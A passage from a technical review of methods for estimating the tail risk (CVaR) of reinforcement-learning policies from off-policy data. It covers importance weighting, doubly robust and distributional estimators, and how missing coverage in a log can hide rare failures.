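Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, used a similar idea to train a cautious Tetris player. At α = 0.01 with 200 games per update, only two games fall in the worst 1%. They altered the transition probabilities of the simulated game and weighted the results to compensate, and training converged more than twice as fast. They chose the alteration by using games from the original simulator to minimise an estimate of $E_f[H^2 f/g]$, where f is the original distribution, g the altered one, and H the quantity to average. When H is the indicator of a bad return, this expectation is the first term of the variance formula above.

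Both methods depend on some knowledge of where the target's failures are. Deo and Murthy (2021), in *Achieving Efficiency in Black-box Simulation of Distribution Tails with Self-structuring Importance Samplers*, get this knowledge from less extreme outcomes. They show that, for a broad class of models, the ideal samplers for bad and for very bad outcomes concentrate on the same regions after rescaling, so a simple transformation of ordinary samples can imitate the ideal sampler. *Efficient Black-Box Importance Sampling for VaR and CVaR Estimation* (2021) extends the guarantee to CVaR. Without such knowledge, sampling from another distribution can make the estimate worse. *Computation of VaR and CVaR using stochastic approximations and unconstrained importance sampling* (2008) notes that the variance of some importance samplers grows as the event becomes rarer, or is even infinite.

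A risk-seeking explorer fails often, as a rare-event sampler does, but its designers chose its behaviour to find high returns or unfamiliar states, without considering how the target fails. In the running example, the ideal sampler would produce cautious failures almost half the time, but only one in 81 of the explorer's failures is cautious. An explorer that favours high-variance actions may help if those actions also cause the target's failures. The optimistic explorer of Keramati and colleagues is less promising, because it stops choosing an action just when the evaluator may want many more samples of that action's bad tail.

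An explorer also controls only its actions. Even the best choice of actions in the example reduces the variance by 30%, because the cautious action still fails only once in 200 attempts. Someone with a simulator could make the cautious action fail more often and use weights to correct for the higher failure rate.

### Choosing which states to query

An evaluator with a suitable simulator can choose where to collect data instead of relying on an explorer. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method for this. The method requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, or a workflow of language-model calls in which the evaluator can write the prompt for an intermediate step without running the steps before it. Each query draws one reward and next state for a chosen state and action. The method pools the results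 for each state–action pair and works backwards from the last step to estimate the distribution of complete returns.

The method's central quantity is the influence of a query outcome, which is the first-order change it causes in the final CVaR estimate, added up over every stage of the episode where the pair can occur. The influence score of pair g, written σ_g, is the standard deviation of this change over the possible outcomes. If the evaluator spends $n_g$ queries on each pair, the mean squared error of CVaR is approximately

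$$\sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}$$

For a fixed total number of queries, the error is smallest when $n_g$ is proportional to σ_g, a rule called Neyman allocation. A pair gets many queries if its outcomes vary and the variation affects the worst episodes, but a state with a predictable outcome gets few, even if the policy visits it constantly.

In the running example, the cautious action scores 14.7 and the bold one 3.3, so the rule assigns 817 of 1,000 queries to the cautious action and 183 to the bold one. The resulting standard error is 0.57, which is lower than the 0.68 from direct testing and much lower than the 1.05 from the explorer's record.

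But the scores depend on failure rates that the evaluator doesn't know. Tail-Influence Sampling estimates the scores from a pilot that queries every pair equally often. It then discards the pilot data and allocates new queries by the estimated scores, except for a small share that it splits equally among the pairs. A pilot that tried the cautious action only 100 times would have a 61% chance of seeing no failure. In that case, the cautious action would get a score of zero, and nearly all the remaining queries would go to the bold action.

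Bourigault and colleagues therefore added an anchored version, which averages the influence-based shares with shares based on how often the policy is expected to visit each pair. In the example, the cautious action would still get nearly half the queries after a misleading pilot. Under their assumptions, which include a quantile strictly inside a block of identical returns, the anchored version's large-sample variance is at most twice that of the best allocation.

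In CliffWalking, a small grid, the agent has to pass a cliff on slippery ground and often slips sideways. At α = 0.1, with an average of 400 queries for each of 149 state–action pairs, the method's mean squared error was 76% lower than that of complete runs with the same number of transitions. It was also 41% lower than that of allocating queries by estimated visits, and 18% lower than that of allocating them by influence on the mean return. With only 50 queries per pair, the method had no clear advantage over allocation by influence on the mean return.

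The results for language models were more mixed. In one workflow, a model answered a multiple-choice question from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, then reconsidered, challenged or verified its answer depending on its stated confidence. With 400 queries per prompt and six calls per run, the plain method did worse than equal allocation for two of six models. The anchored version fixed this and had the lowest error for five of the six.

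In a second workflow, models reviewed numerical answers about financial reports. For six-call reviews, the abstract reports errors 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than those from complete runs, but those figures are for Phi-4-mini at the largest budget tested. For the other model, Qwen3-4B, which rarely varied its answers, complete runs remained better. All these tests measured statistical accuracy by sampling from stored response distributions, without live model calls.

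Someone who has only an explorer's log can't use this method, because a log gives no way to go back to a state and try it again. One of the paper's theoretical results is useful anyway. Let x* be the highest possible return. If returns below x* occur with a probability smaller than α, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{E[G] - (1-\alpha)\,x^*}{\alpha}$$

When returns below the maximum x* have total probability at most α, the worst fraction α contains all of them, and returns of x* fill the rest. CVaR is then a linear function of the mean, so the best allocation for estimating one is also best for the other. This explains some of the weaker results with language models. On the financial questions, failures were often so rare that a tail-specific score added nothing to the mean-based score, which was easier to learn.

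The running example doesn't meet the condition, because the highest return is 2 and the target usually gets 1. Applying the formula anyway gives −19.2, an impossible value. If a successful bold action also returned 1, the condition would hold. The mean would be 0.89275, and the formula would give (0.89275 − 0.95)/0.05 = −1.145, the same CVaR as before. The formula always holds if the evaluator first replaces all returns above the α-quantile with the quantile and uses the quantile as x*. Methods for estimating mean returns can therefore estimate CVaR too, but dividing by α magnifies their errors, just as it magnifies errors in the CDF.

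### Mixing in the target's own episodes

If the evaluator can run the target at least a few times, there is a simple way to limit the weights. Suppose the target runs a fraction η of the episodes from start to finish and the explorer runs the rest. The evaluator can treat all of them as data from one mixed source and weight each episode by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the mixture:

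$$w_{\text{mix}} = \frac{P_\pi(h)}{\eta P_\pi(h) + (1-\eta)P_\beta(h)} = \frac{w}{\eta w + 1 - \eta} \le \frac{1}{\eta}$$

The environment's probabilities cancel as before. If the target runs a fifth of the episodes, no weight can exceed 5, however long the episode is. This holds because one policy controls each episode throughout. If the policy were instead drawn at random at every step, the limit of 1/η would apply to each step separately, and the product of the step weights could still grow over a long episode.

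The formula is the same as Metelli and colleagues' correction with s = −1 and λ = η. Here it introduces no bias because the data actually come from the mixture.

Statisticians call this defensive importance sampling, and Corso and colleagues note that it bounds the variance. Since no weight exceeds 1/η, n times the variance of F̂(t) is at most F(t)/η − F(t)². For rare failures, this bound is almost the same as the value from using the target's episodes alone, so adding data from even a badly chosen explorer can do very little harm.

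The table gives the results for 1,000 episodes in the running example.

| Share run by the target | Bold actions | Variance relative to direct testing | Standard error of CVaR | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 2.36 | 1.05 | 81 |
| 20% | 65% | 1.37 | 0.80 | 67 |
| 50% | 43% | 0.86 | 0.64 | 45 |
| 81% | 19% | 0.70 | 0.57 | 23 |
| All | 5% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 10 |

The weights require both policies' probabilities for every recorded action, including the explorer's probabilities for actions that the target took, so developers need to keep a working copy of the explorer as well as its log. If the explorer changed during training, they need a copy of each version, and the denominator must average over them all in proportion to the episodes each one ran. Without the copies, an evaluator can still give the target's episodes a weight of 1 and the explorer's their original weights.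 The estimate remains unbiased, but the limit on the weights no longer holds.

### Why not just run the cautious policy?

If the target can be run for some episodes, one could object that running it for all of them would be simpler. Direct testing doesn't require weights, stored probabilities or the assumption that the log is complete. In the example, it also has a lower standard error than the estimate from the explorer's record.

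The objection does not account for data that already exist. Suppose the evaluator has the explorer's 1,000 episodes and can run the target 200 times. The standard error is 1.53 from the target runs alone and 1.05 from the explorer's record alone. Weighting all 1,200 episodes against the mixture reduces it to 0.76, about what 820 target runs would give. The explorer's record alone is as precise as 424 target runs, so the combination exceeds the total of 624 by about 196 runs. This gain arises because the explorer's episodes contain many bold failures and the target's runs supply more attempts at the cautious action. Pooling the episodes with their original weights would lose much of this benefit and give a standard error of 0.91.

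The objection is stronger when nobody has collected any data yet and failures do real damage. According to the table, letting the explorer run 19% of the episodes reduces the variance by 30% but raises the expected number of failures from 10 to 23. The evaluator could instead run only the target, for more than twice as many episodes, and get a more precise estimate with the same expected number of failures. Even in the favourable case, where the cautious action never fails, the explorer reduces the variance by a factor of 17 but fails 16 times as often, so its advantage per failure is negligible.

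A developer who bears the consequences of every failure should therefore normally run the target policy, provided the first failures are tolerable. Bold data are well worth using when the failures happen in a simulator, or when they have already happened because the explorer was run for another reason. Even then, the evaluator should add as many complete runs of the target policy as the budget and the danger allow.

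## Long episodes and the use of models

The running example has had one decision per episode so far. When an episode has several decisions, its weight is the product of its steps' weights, which tends to become very large or very small. Suppose each episode has ten decisions with the same odds as before, and the return is the sum of the ten rewards. A failure gives a reward of −10 for that decision but doesn't end the episode. The target's CVaR at α = 0.05 is then −1.89.

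An episode of ten cautious actions has a weight of 4.75¹⁰, or about 5.8 million. Nearly 60% of the target's episodes are like this, but the explorer produces one about once in ten million episodes. A typical explorer episode has two cautious actions and eight bold ones, and its weight is about five billionths.

Because the decisions are independent, the average squared weight, E_β[w²], also multiplies across them. It is 4.52 for one decision and about 3.5 million for ten. The table shows how this affects an evaluator who uses 1,000 of the explorer's episodes to estimate the probability that an episode contains at least one failure.

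| Decisions per episode | Average squared weight | Tail weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.52 | 2.35 | 424 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 10.6 | 93 |
| 3 | 92 | 48 | 20 |
| 5 | 1,880 | 985 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.5 million | 1.9 million | 0.0005 |

Long episodes also eliminate the advantage of using the explorer's data when only the bold action can fail. In that case, the tail weight is 0.0625 for a single decision but about 50,000 for ten. This is because a failing episode under the target policy usually contains one bold action and nine cautious ones, and the explorer hardly ever takes nine cautious actions in one episode.

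*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem with deterministic target policies. If an episode contains one action that the target policy would never take, the whole episode gets a weight of zero, even if the two policies agree at every other step.

### Checking the weights

The collapse can produce a plausible-looking CVaR estimate. In about 92% of logs with 1,000 ten-decision episodes, the weights average less than 0.05, so the estimated CDF never reaches α. In this case, Chandak and colleagues use the largest recorded return as the threshold, which gives an estimated CVaR above 15 in most of these logs, even though the target's mean return is only 9.4.

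The simplest check is therefore whether the weights average roughly 1. The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is less reliable here because it can never give a value below 1. The theoretical value for ten decisions, 1,000/E_β[w²], is about 0.0003, so a computed value of 2 or 3 may come from a log with almost no information about the target.

Another diagnostic is the tail index of the weights. If the probability of a weight above x falls roughly in proportion to $x^{-k}$ for large x, the tail index is k, and only moments of order below k are finite. When k is above 2, the variance is finite and standard errors are meaningful. When k is between 1 and 2, the estimate converges to the right value, but its variance is infinite and a standard error computed from the log is misleading.

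Such weights can arise in the running example if the episode length is random. Suppose that after each decision the episode continues with probability 0.9, which gives ten decisions on average. The average squared weight is then infinite, because each further decision multiplies the squared weight by 4.52 on average, while the chance of getting that far falls by only 10%. The tail index k is about 1.08, the solution of 0.9 · E_β[wᵏ] = 1, where w is the weight of one step. With exactly ten decisions, no weight can exceed 5.8 million, so every moment is finite, but the two cases would be hard to tell apart from a log of 1,000 episodes.

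An evaluator can estimate the index by taking the k largest weights in the log, averaging the logarithms of their ratios to the next largest weight, and inverting the result. For the tail of returns, this calculation should include only the records with bad returns, since their weights determine the variance of F̂(t). The estimate depends on the logged weights, so it can miss a problem caused by episodes the explorer almost never produces. Running the target policy for some complete episodes limits the weights directly.

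### A recursion for the distribution

When estimating a mean return, an evaluator can slow the growth of the weights by weighting each reward separately, because the mean return is the sum of the mean rewards. A reward depends only on the actions up to its own step, so its weight includes only the ratios up to that step. The first of the ten rewards then has a weight of at most 4.75 instead of 5.8 million.

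Whether the return is at most t depends on all the rewards together, so the indicator 1{G ≤ t} doesn't break up into one term per step. An evaluator can leave out the later ratios only once the indicator's value is certain, for example when even the best remaining rewards would leave the return below t.

The solution is to add the return so far to the state. The evaluator can then treat 1{G ≤ t} as a single reward at the end of the episode, which makes F(t) the mean return of the modified problem. Methods that estimate means by working backwards from the last step can then be used again.

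Huang and colleagues do this by adjusting the threshold as the episode proceeds. Let $F_s(t)$ be the probability that the return from state s onwards is at most t. This return is R + γG′, where R is the next reward, γ the discount factor and G′ the return from the next state S′. It is at most t exactly when G′ is at most (t − R)/γ, so

$$F_s(t) = E_\pi\Big[F_{S'}\Big(\frac{t-R}{\gamma}\Big)\,\Big|\,s\Big] = E_\beta\Big[w(A,s)\,F_{S'}\Big(\frac{t-R}{\gamma}\Big)\,\Big|\,s\Big]$$

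The second form uses the weight of a single action, w(A,s) = π(A|s)/β(A|s), to replace the target's actions with the explorer's. At the end of the episode no reward remains, so F(t) is 1 if t is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. This recursion is the CDF Bellman equation, which extends one that Sobel published in 1982 for deterministic rewards.

For example, take two decisions without discounting and t = −9. If the first reward is 1, the second must be −10. If the first is −10, the second must be at most 1. If the first is 2, no second reward is low enough. The probability is therefore

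0.94525 × 0.00975 + 0.00975 × 0.955 = 0.0185.

Applying the weighted form of the equation to each recorded episode gives the same estimate as weighting whole episodes, with the same variance. But it also lets the evaluator insert a model's prediction at every step.

The 2022 paper also compares two unbiased ways to estimate the probability of a return at or below t. An evaluator can add up the weights of the returns at or below t, or add up the weights of the returns above t and subtract the result from 1. For the failure probability in the one-decision example, the variance per episode is 0.0228 with the first method and 3.51 with the second. One sentence in the paper recommends the second method for the lower tail of rewards, but the first is better according to the paper's own variance formula, as it is in the example. Huang and colleagues also propose choosing whichever method has the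 lower sample variance at each t. But if the log contains no failures, the first method has a sample variance of zero, so this rule selects it and estimates the failure probability as zero.

### Correcting a model with weighted records

The direct method estimates the return distribution from a model of the environment, without importance weights. The evaluator estimates the rewards and transitions from the log, then uses them to compute the CDF of the return under the target policy. The variance can be much lower than with weighting, but any error in the model carries over into the estimate.

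The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and corrects it with weighted records. In *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, their 2021 paper on single decisions, Huang and colleagues define it as

$$\hat F_{DR}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\bar F_{s_i}(t) + w_i\big(1\{G_i \le t\} - \bar F_{s_i,a_i}(t)\big)\Big]$$

$\bar F_{s,a}(t)$ is the model's CDF after action a in state s, and $\bar F_s(t)$ is its average over the target's actions. The average of $w\,\bar F_{s,a}(t)$ over the explorer's actions equals $\bar F_s(t)$, so the two model terms cancel in expectation. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the model is wrong, provided the evaluator fits the model on other data. In both of their papers, Huang and colleagues fit the model on one half of the log, apply the correction with the other half, then swap the halves and average the results.

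Suppose a model for the one-decision example predicts that the cautious action never fails and that the bold action fails 10% of the time. The model's estimate of the target policy's failure probability is then 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. In the expected 1,000 records, the corrections from the bold action cancel, since 80 × 0.0625 × 0.9 = 720 × 0.0625 × 0.1. The one cautious failure adds 4.75/1,000 = 0.00475, which brings the estimate to the true value of 0.00975.

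If the evaluator also has to estimate the explorer's action probabilities, the estimator converges to the truth as long as either the estimated probabilities or the model does, so statisticians call it doubly robust. Its bias is the model's error times the relative error in the estimated action probability, averaged over the target's actions. If the evaluator used the model above and estimated the explorer's probability of the cautious action as 0.22 when it was really 0.2, the expected estimate would be 0.0093, slightly too low.

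A good model barely reduces the variance in this example. Huang and colleagues show that the variance comes from randomness in states, actions and outcomes, and that a good model removes only the part caused by the explorer's choice of actions. Even a perfect model only reduces the variance of the failure probability from 0.02278 to 0.02273. Estimating the explorer's probabilities gives the same reduction.

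### Correcting the model over a whole episode

With the CDF Bellman equation, an evaluator can apply the same correction at every step:

$$\hat F_h(t) = \bar F_{s_h}(t) + w(a_h,s_h)\Big[\hat F_{h+1}\Big(\frac{t-r_h}{\gamma}\Big) - \bar F_{s_h,a_h}(t)\Big]$$

The calculation runs backwards through each recorded episode. It starts after the last step with an estimate of 1 if the threshold is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. At each earlier step, it takes the model's prediction for that state and adds the weighted difference between the next step's estimate and the model's prediction for the recorded action. The estimated CDF is the average of the first-step estimates over all episodes. The recursion is a better basis for code than the expanded formula printed in the 2022 paper, which subtracts one reward too many from each of the model's thresholds.

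With a perfect model, this estimator can reach the Cramér–Rao lower bound, the smallest variance an unbiased estimator can have. Huang and colleagues prove this for problems with finitely many states and actions, no discounting, and states that can each occur at only one step. Their proof also assumes that the return so far identifies the entire history, as it would in a branching tree.

However, the weights still grow even with a perfect model. In estimating the probability of at least one failure in ten decisions, a perfect model reduces the variance per episode from about 175,000 to 22,000. With 1,000 of the explorer's episodes, the standard error is still 4.7, although the probability itself can't exceed 1.

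The direct method does far better here if the evaluator knows that all ten decisions have the same odds. The 1,000 episodes contain about 2,000 cautious actions and 8,000 bold ones. Pooling each action's outcomes across the ten decisions gives an estimate of its failure rate, and the evaluator can use these rates to calculate the probability of a failure in ten decisions with a standard error of 0.014. Direct testing would need 444 of the target's episodes to be as precise. This is consistent with the lower bound, which applies to problems where each step has its own states and nothing learned at one step helps at another.

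This precision depends on assuming that the odds never change. If ten cautious actions in a row wore out a component and made failure more likely, the explorer's log would almost certainly contain no episode that showed this. The weighted correction would remove the resulting bias on average, but in a log of this size it would add far more error than it removed. One compromise in the 2022 paper is to normalise the weights separately at each step, which introduces some bias but usually makes the estimate more stable.

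### Making the estimate a valid CDF

Because the doubly robust estimator subtracts model predictions, the estimated CDF can become negative or fall as t rises. Suppose the model for the one-decision example has the right failure rates but places the cautious action's failures at −5 instead of −10. Suppose also that the log has 220 cautious actions, one of which failed, and the expected proportion of bold failures. The estimate is then 0.00975 at −10 and 0.00928 at −5, even though a return of at most −5 can't be less likely than a return of at most −10.

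Both papers repair the estimate by replacing its value at each t with the highest value it has reached at or below t, then clipping the result to between 0 and 1. In the example, the repaired estimate stays at 0.00975 when t reaches −5.

This repair errs on the side of caution: below the quantile it can only raise the estimated probability of a bad return, so it can only lower the estimated CVaR. Capping the weights has the opposite effect. However, the repair carries a chance peak at a very low return through to every higher return, so it can make a noisy estimate much too pessimistic. Huang and colleagues mention other monotone fits and repairing each record's contribution before averaging, but they leave open which works best.

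### Tests of the doubly robust estimator

The 2021 experiments turned classification datasets into single-decision problems in which the policy chose a label and received a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 otherwise. On the PageBlocks dataset, where the model fitted well, the doubly robust estimator needed about a tenth as much data as weighting alone to reach the same error in the CDF. On OptDigits, the model was poor at first, and the estimator did slightly worse than weighting until the log had about 1,000 records, after which it did better. Huang and colleagues report similar patterns across nine datasets.

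These tests included CVaR only at level 0.5, which is not a rare tail. With rewards of 0 and 1, it also adds little to a test of the mean. If the target is right more than half the time, its CVaR at 0.5 is 1 minus twice its error rate, which is a linear function of the mean reward.

The 2022 experiments used episodes of up to 200 steps. The first environment was a version of CliffWalking with 4 rows and 12 columns. Each move earned −1, falling off the cliff earned −100, and a random push towards the cliff occurred with probability 0.05. The second was a diabetes simulator with six possible insulin doses. Each step earned +1 when blood glucose was in the healthy range, −1 when it was too high and −2 when it was too low. In both environments, the explorer mixed the target policy with uniformly random actions. To imitate an imperfect model in CliffWalking, the researchers gave the model the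 wrong episode length, 201 steps.

The doubly robust estimators had lower errors than every method based on weights alone, for both the CDF and the risk measures, over 1,000 repetitions in CliffWalking and 100 in the simulator. At very small sample sizes, the direct method sometimes had even lower errors. Huang and colleagues show the errors only as curves.

The risk measures in these experiments included "CVaR 0.25". Under the definition in the paper's theory, this is the average of the worst 75% of outcomes, but the description of the experiments implies the worst 25%. Neither range is limited to rare outcomes, and the explorer was again partly a copy of the target policy, so the experiments have the same limits as the tests of weighting alone. They are still good evidence that a model helps in long episodes.

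### Learning the distribution by regression

Another group of methods avoids importance weights altogether and learns the return distribution from individual transitions. *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees* introduces one called fitted likelihood estimation. It starts at the last step of the episode, where it fits a model of the reward for each state and action. It then moves back one step at a time:

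1. For each recorded transition, draw the action that the target would take in the next state.
2. Draw a remaining return for that state and action from the model fitted in the previous round.
3. Add the recorded reward to get a simulated return.
4. Fit a new model by maximum likelihood, so that it gives these simulated returns as high a probability as possible.

Any model that can generate samples and give their probabilities will work, such as a mixture of normal distributions. Errors from successive steps add up instead of multiplying, which is a major advantage in long episodes. The proof assumes that the model family can represent the distribution produced at each step and that the data cover the situations the target policy would encounter.

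The paper measures error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For returns between 0 and H, it proves that the error in CVaR is at most 2H/α times this distance, which is twice the factor for errors in the CDF. In the running example, a distance of 0.001 allows an error of up to 0.48 in CVaR.

The experiments didn't come close to that accuracy. The main test was a "combination lock" of 20 steps, in which one wrong action puts the agent on a bad path for the rest of the episode. The target policy chose its action at random one time in seven. The data had 10,000 samples for each path at each step. The best version, a mixture of normal distributions, had an estimated total variation distance of 0.039 from the true distribution at the first step. The distance was 0.071 for an older method that divides returns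 into fixed bins, 0.292 for a diffusion model, and 0.603 for a method that learns a fixed set of quantiles. Even 0.039 is four times the target's total failure probability in the running example. The main experiments did not measure CVaR.

In *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a neural network that takes a state, an action and a level τ between 0 and 1 and returns the τ-quantile of the return. Each training round simulates returns much as fitted likelihood estimation does, but draws the remaining return by giving the previous round's network a random level. It then draws another random level τ for each record. The penalty is τ times the gap between the simulated return and the new network's τ-quantile if the return is above the quantile, and 1 − τ times the gap if it is below. The true quantile minimises the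 average penalty.

Kuang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, learning the entire return distribution takes about as much data as learning only its mean. They measure error by the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average gap between the estimated and true quantiles over all levels. This distance also bounds the error in CVaR, which is the average of the quantiles at levels from 0 to α. A distance of ε can mean an error of up to ε/α in CVaR, if the whole gap is in the tail.

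Those assumptions require the quantiles to vary smoothly with the level, and returns near each quantile to have a probability density above some positive minimum. A rare disaster that is separate from ordinary outcomes fits both conditions poorly. In the running example, the target's quantile jumps from −10 to 1 at level 0.00975, with no returns in between. The random levels also rarely fall in the tail. In one pass through 1,000 one-decision records, about 200 are cautious, and only about one of those would get a level below 0.005, where the cautious action's quantile is −10.

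Kuang and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, a simulated balancing task, with 40% to 100% of the actions coming from the target policy. The Wasserstein error was lower with more data and when more of the actions came from the target. They used 1,000 runs of the target as the true distribution, and only about ten of those runs would fall in the worst 1%. In a small test with heavy-tailed rewards, the method's mean squared error for the mean return was 0.00093, compared with 0.0113 for a network trained to predict the mean directly. In a third test, they used hospital records to compare the estimated mean values of sepsis treatments. These results are useful for means and whole distributions, but they did not report CVaR for any of the tests.

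### A good average fit with a wrong tail

An overall measure of fit can be very misleading, as the model that treats the cautious action as perfectly safe shows. With one decision per episode, its predictions are wrong for only 0.5% of cautious actions and exactly right for the bold action.

| Measure | Result for this model |
|---|---|
| Error in the mean return | 0.052 |
| Total variation distance | 0.005 |
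| Wasserstein-1 distance | 0.052 |
| Error in CVaR at α = 0.05 | 1.045 |

The model gives a CVaR of −0.1, but the true value is −1.145. All of the model's error lies in the worst 5% of episodes, so with α = 0.05 its error in CVaR is 20 times its error in the mean.

Testing the model on held-out data may not reveal the mistake. Only one in 1,000 of the explorer's episodes is a cautious failure, so a held-out half of the log, with 500 episodes, has a 61% chance of containing none. Four-fifths of the records also follow the bold action, which the explorer prefers, so a model with limited flexibility will tend to fit those records best.

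The experiments already described show signs of this problem. In CliffWalking, Huang and colleagues found that the direct method estimated the low-cost tail well and the high-cost tail poorly. In the 2021 tests on OptDigits, its overall CDF error looked competitive, but its estimates of risk measures were relatively poor. Huang and colleagues attribute this to poor approximation in the parts of the distribution that matter for those measures.

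Assuming a shape for the distribution is riskier still. Suppose we estimate only the mean and variance of the target's returns and calculate CVaR as if the returns were normally distributed. In the running example, the mean is 0.938 and the standard deviation is 1.105. At α = 0.05 the normal formula gives −1.34, reasonably close to the true −1.145, but at α = 0.01 it gives −2.0, while the true value is −9.7. The agreement at 5% is a coincidence, because a normal distribution with this mean and variance has almost no probability near −10. Without assuming a shape, we can conclude from the mean and variance only that CVaR at α = 0.01 is no lower than about −10.1.

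An evaluator who uses a doubly robust estimate should therefore report the model's prediction and the weighted correction separately at low returns. Here the model predicts a failure probability of 0.005 and the correction adds 0.00475, which would show that the model misses about half the failures. But a small correction is weak evidence that the model is right, because the correction is also close to zero when the log happens to contain no cautious failure. In that case, the model's estimate of −0.1 barely changes.

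## What the explorer's data leave out

If the log contains no failure that followed a cautious action, weighted and model-based estimates will both be misleading. A log can omit what an evaluator needs in three ways. The explorer may never take one of the target policy's actions in some state. It may seldom reach a state that the target often visits. Or an action it takes often may have a rare outcome that hasn't happened yet. More data from the same explorer can fix the last two problems, though sometimes only after an enormous number of episodes, but it can't fill in an action the explorer never takes.

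### Actions the explorer never takes

Suppose that in the one-decision example the target takes the cautious action in 94% of episodes and a third action, which the explorer never takes, in 1%. No weight can correct for this, because the denominator is the explorer's probability of taking the third action, which is zero. Two environments that differ only in what the third action does would produce the same log, so no method could tell them apart from the log, however long it is.

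The target's CVaR still depends on the third action's returns, which the log doesn't determine. The other two actions contribute a failure probability of 0.94 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0097. If the third action never fails, the target's CVaR at α = 0.05 is −1.13. If it always returns −10, the failure probability is 0.0197 and the CVaR is −3.33. The uncertainty about the mean return is much smaller, at most 0.12.

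This calculation works for longer episodes too. Let m be the probability that an episode of the target includes an action the explorer never takes in that state. The worst case gives all those episodes the lowest possible return, $x_{\min}$. If m is below α,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha \ge \frac{m\,x_{\min} + (\alpha - m)\,R}{\alpha}$$

where R is the average return over the worst α − m of the remaining episodes. Once m reaches α, the bound is simply $x_{\min}$. At α = 0.05, the data must therefore account for more than 95% of the target's episodes before they rule out the worst possible CVaR. The bound also requires a known lowest return, which a simulator may have but a hospital may not.

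Missing actions are easy to find if the log includes the explorer's probabilities. In each recorded state, the evaluator adds up the target's probabilities for actions that the explorer had no chance of taking, which here gives exactly 0.01. The average weight is a much less sensitive check, because its expected value is 0.99 instead of 1, but with 1,000 records it varies by about 0.06 by chance.

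Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that weights can be infinite when the data-collecting policy isn't random enough. An explorer that always takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate has this problem wherever the target policy takes a different action. Operators of single-decision systems such as recommenders often make a small share of choices uniformly at random to keep their logs usable, and developers who control an explorer can do the same.

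### States the explorer seldom reaches

In an example with four decisions per episode, one state, perhaps with a worn component, can be reached only by taking three cautious actions in a row. The target policy reaches it in 86% of episodes and the explorer in 0.8%. In 1,000 episodes, the explorer reaches it about eight times and takes a fourth cautious action in only one or two of those.

If the cautious action fails there once in 200 attempts, the explorer needs 125,000 episodes on average to produce one such failure, compared with about 250 for the target policy. When the failure does appear in the explorer's log, it has a weight of 509, so the estimate is still very unstable.

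More data eventually solve this problem if the explorer keeps visiting the state. An explorer that learns, such as Keramati and colleagues' optimistic one, may stop visiting it, so the later part of a long log can contain less of the data the evaluator needs than the early part.

### Failures that haven't happened yet

In the original one-decision example, the explorer takes the cautious action in a fifth of its episodes, so neither of the previous problems arises. But in only one episode in 1,000 does the explorer take the cautious action and see it fail. A log of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no such failure. The table shows the estimates from such a log if everything else occurs in its expected proportions.

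| Cautious failures in 1,000 records | Probability | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | −0.1 |
| 1 | 37% | −1.1 |
| 2 | 18% | −2.2 |
| 3 or more | 8% | −3.2 or lower |

The estimates average roughly the true value of −1.145, but an evaluator has only one log. More than a third of logs make the target policy look far safer than it is.

The evaluator can't tell from the weights whether a cautious action has failed, because their average, largest value and usual effective sample size are the same either way. The standard error is also misleading. It is 0.12 when computed from a log without a cautious failure, so the evaluator would report a CVaR of −0.1 ± 0.12, although the true value is almost nine standard errors lower.

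More data from the explorer help. About 3,000 episodes give a 95% chance of at least one cautious failure, although one failure is too few to estimate a rate well. The target's own episodes can also miss the failure, but about 630 of them would give the same chance.

Rarer and more severe outcomes are harder to detect. Suppose the cautious action also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of returning −1,000. This would lower the target's CVaR by another 1.9, nearly as much as all the ordinary failures combined, but 98% of 1,000-episode logs would not contain such a return.

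The danger grows when developers use the same log to choose among several policies. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions whose mean rewards are 1 and 0, with noise of standard deviation 1. The log contains one observation of the worse action, and the rest are of the better one. Choosing the action with the higher observed average loses at least 0.075 in reward on average, no matter how long the log is, because noise sometimes lifts the single observation above the better action's average.

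Choosing a policy by its estimated CVaR has the same weakness. If five candidate policies each rely on a different cautious action, and the log contains 200 attempts at each action, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the five actions has no recorded failures. The policy that relies on that action will tend to get the best estimate, even if all five are equally dangerous.

### Measuring coverage

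Theorists usually measure coverage by the concentrability coefficient. It is the largest ratio of the target's visits to the explorer's over all pairs of a state s and an action a:

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}$$

Here $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the state–action pair's share of the target's visits, often with later steps counting less, and $d^D(s,a)$ is its share of the data. The coefficient $C_\pi$ is infinite if the target visits a pair that the data-collecting distribution never produces. For methods that estimate mean returns by learning state–action values, Jiang and Xie show that the error is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C_\pi/n}$, where $n$ is the number of recorded transitions.

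This coefficient can be far smaller than the weights of whole episodes. In the ten-decision example, the same choice occurs ten times, so C_π is 4.75, whereas an episode's weight can reach 5.8 million. That is why a model that pooled each action's outcomes did so well there. Such a model needs data only on the individual states and actions, while weighting whole episodes requires the explorer to produce the target's sequences of actions.

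The theory requires the recorded state to contain everything that affects what happens next. It also requires the family of value functions to satisfy Bellman completeness, which means that working back one step from any function in the family gives another function in the family. Without this property, a common regression method can diverge even with unlimited data and a family that contains the correct function.

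A more serious limitation for tail evaluation is that concentrability depends only on visits, not on outcomes. In the one-decision example, it is 4.75 whether or not the log contains a failure from the cautious action. Even a log collected by the target policy, for which concentrability would be 1, can miss a rare failure.

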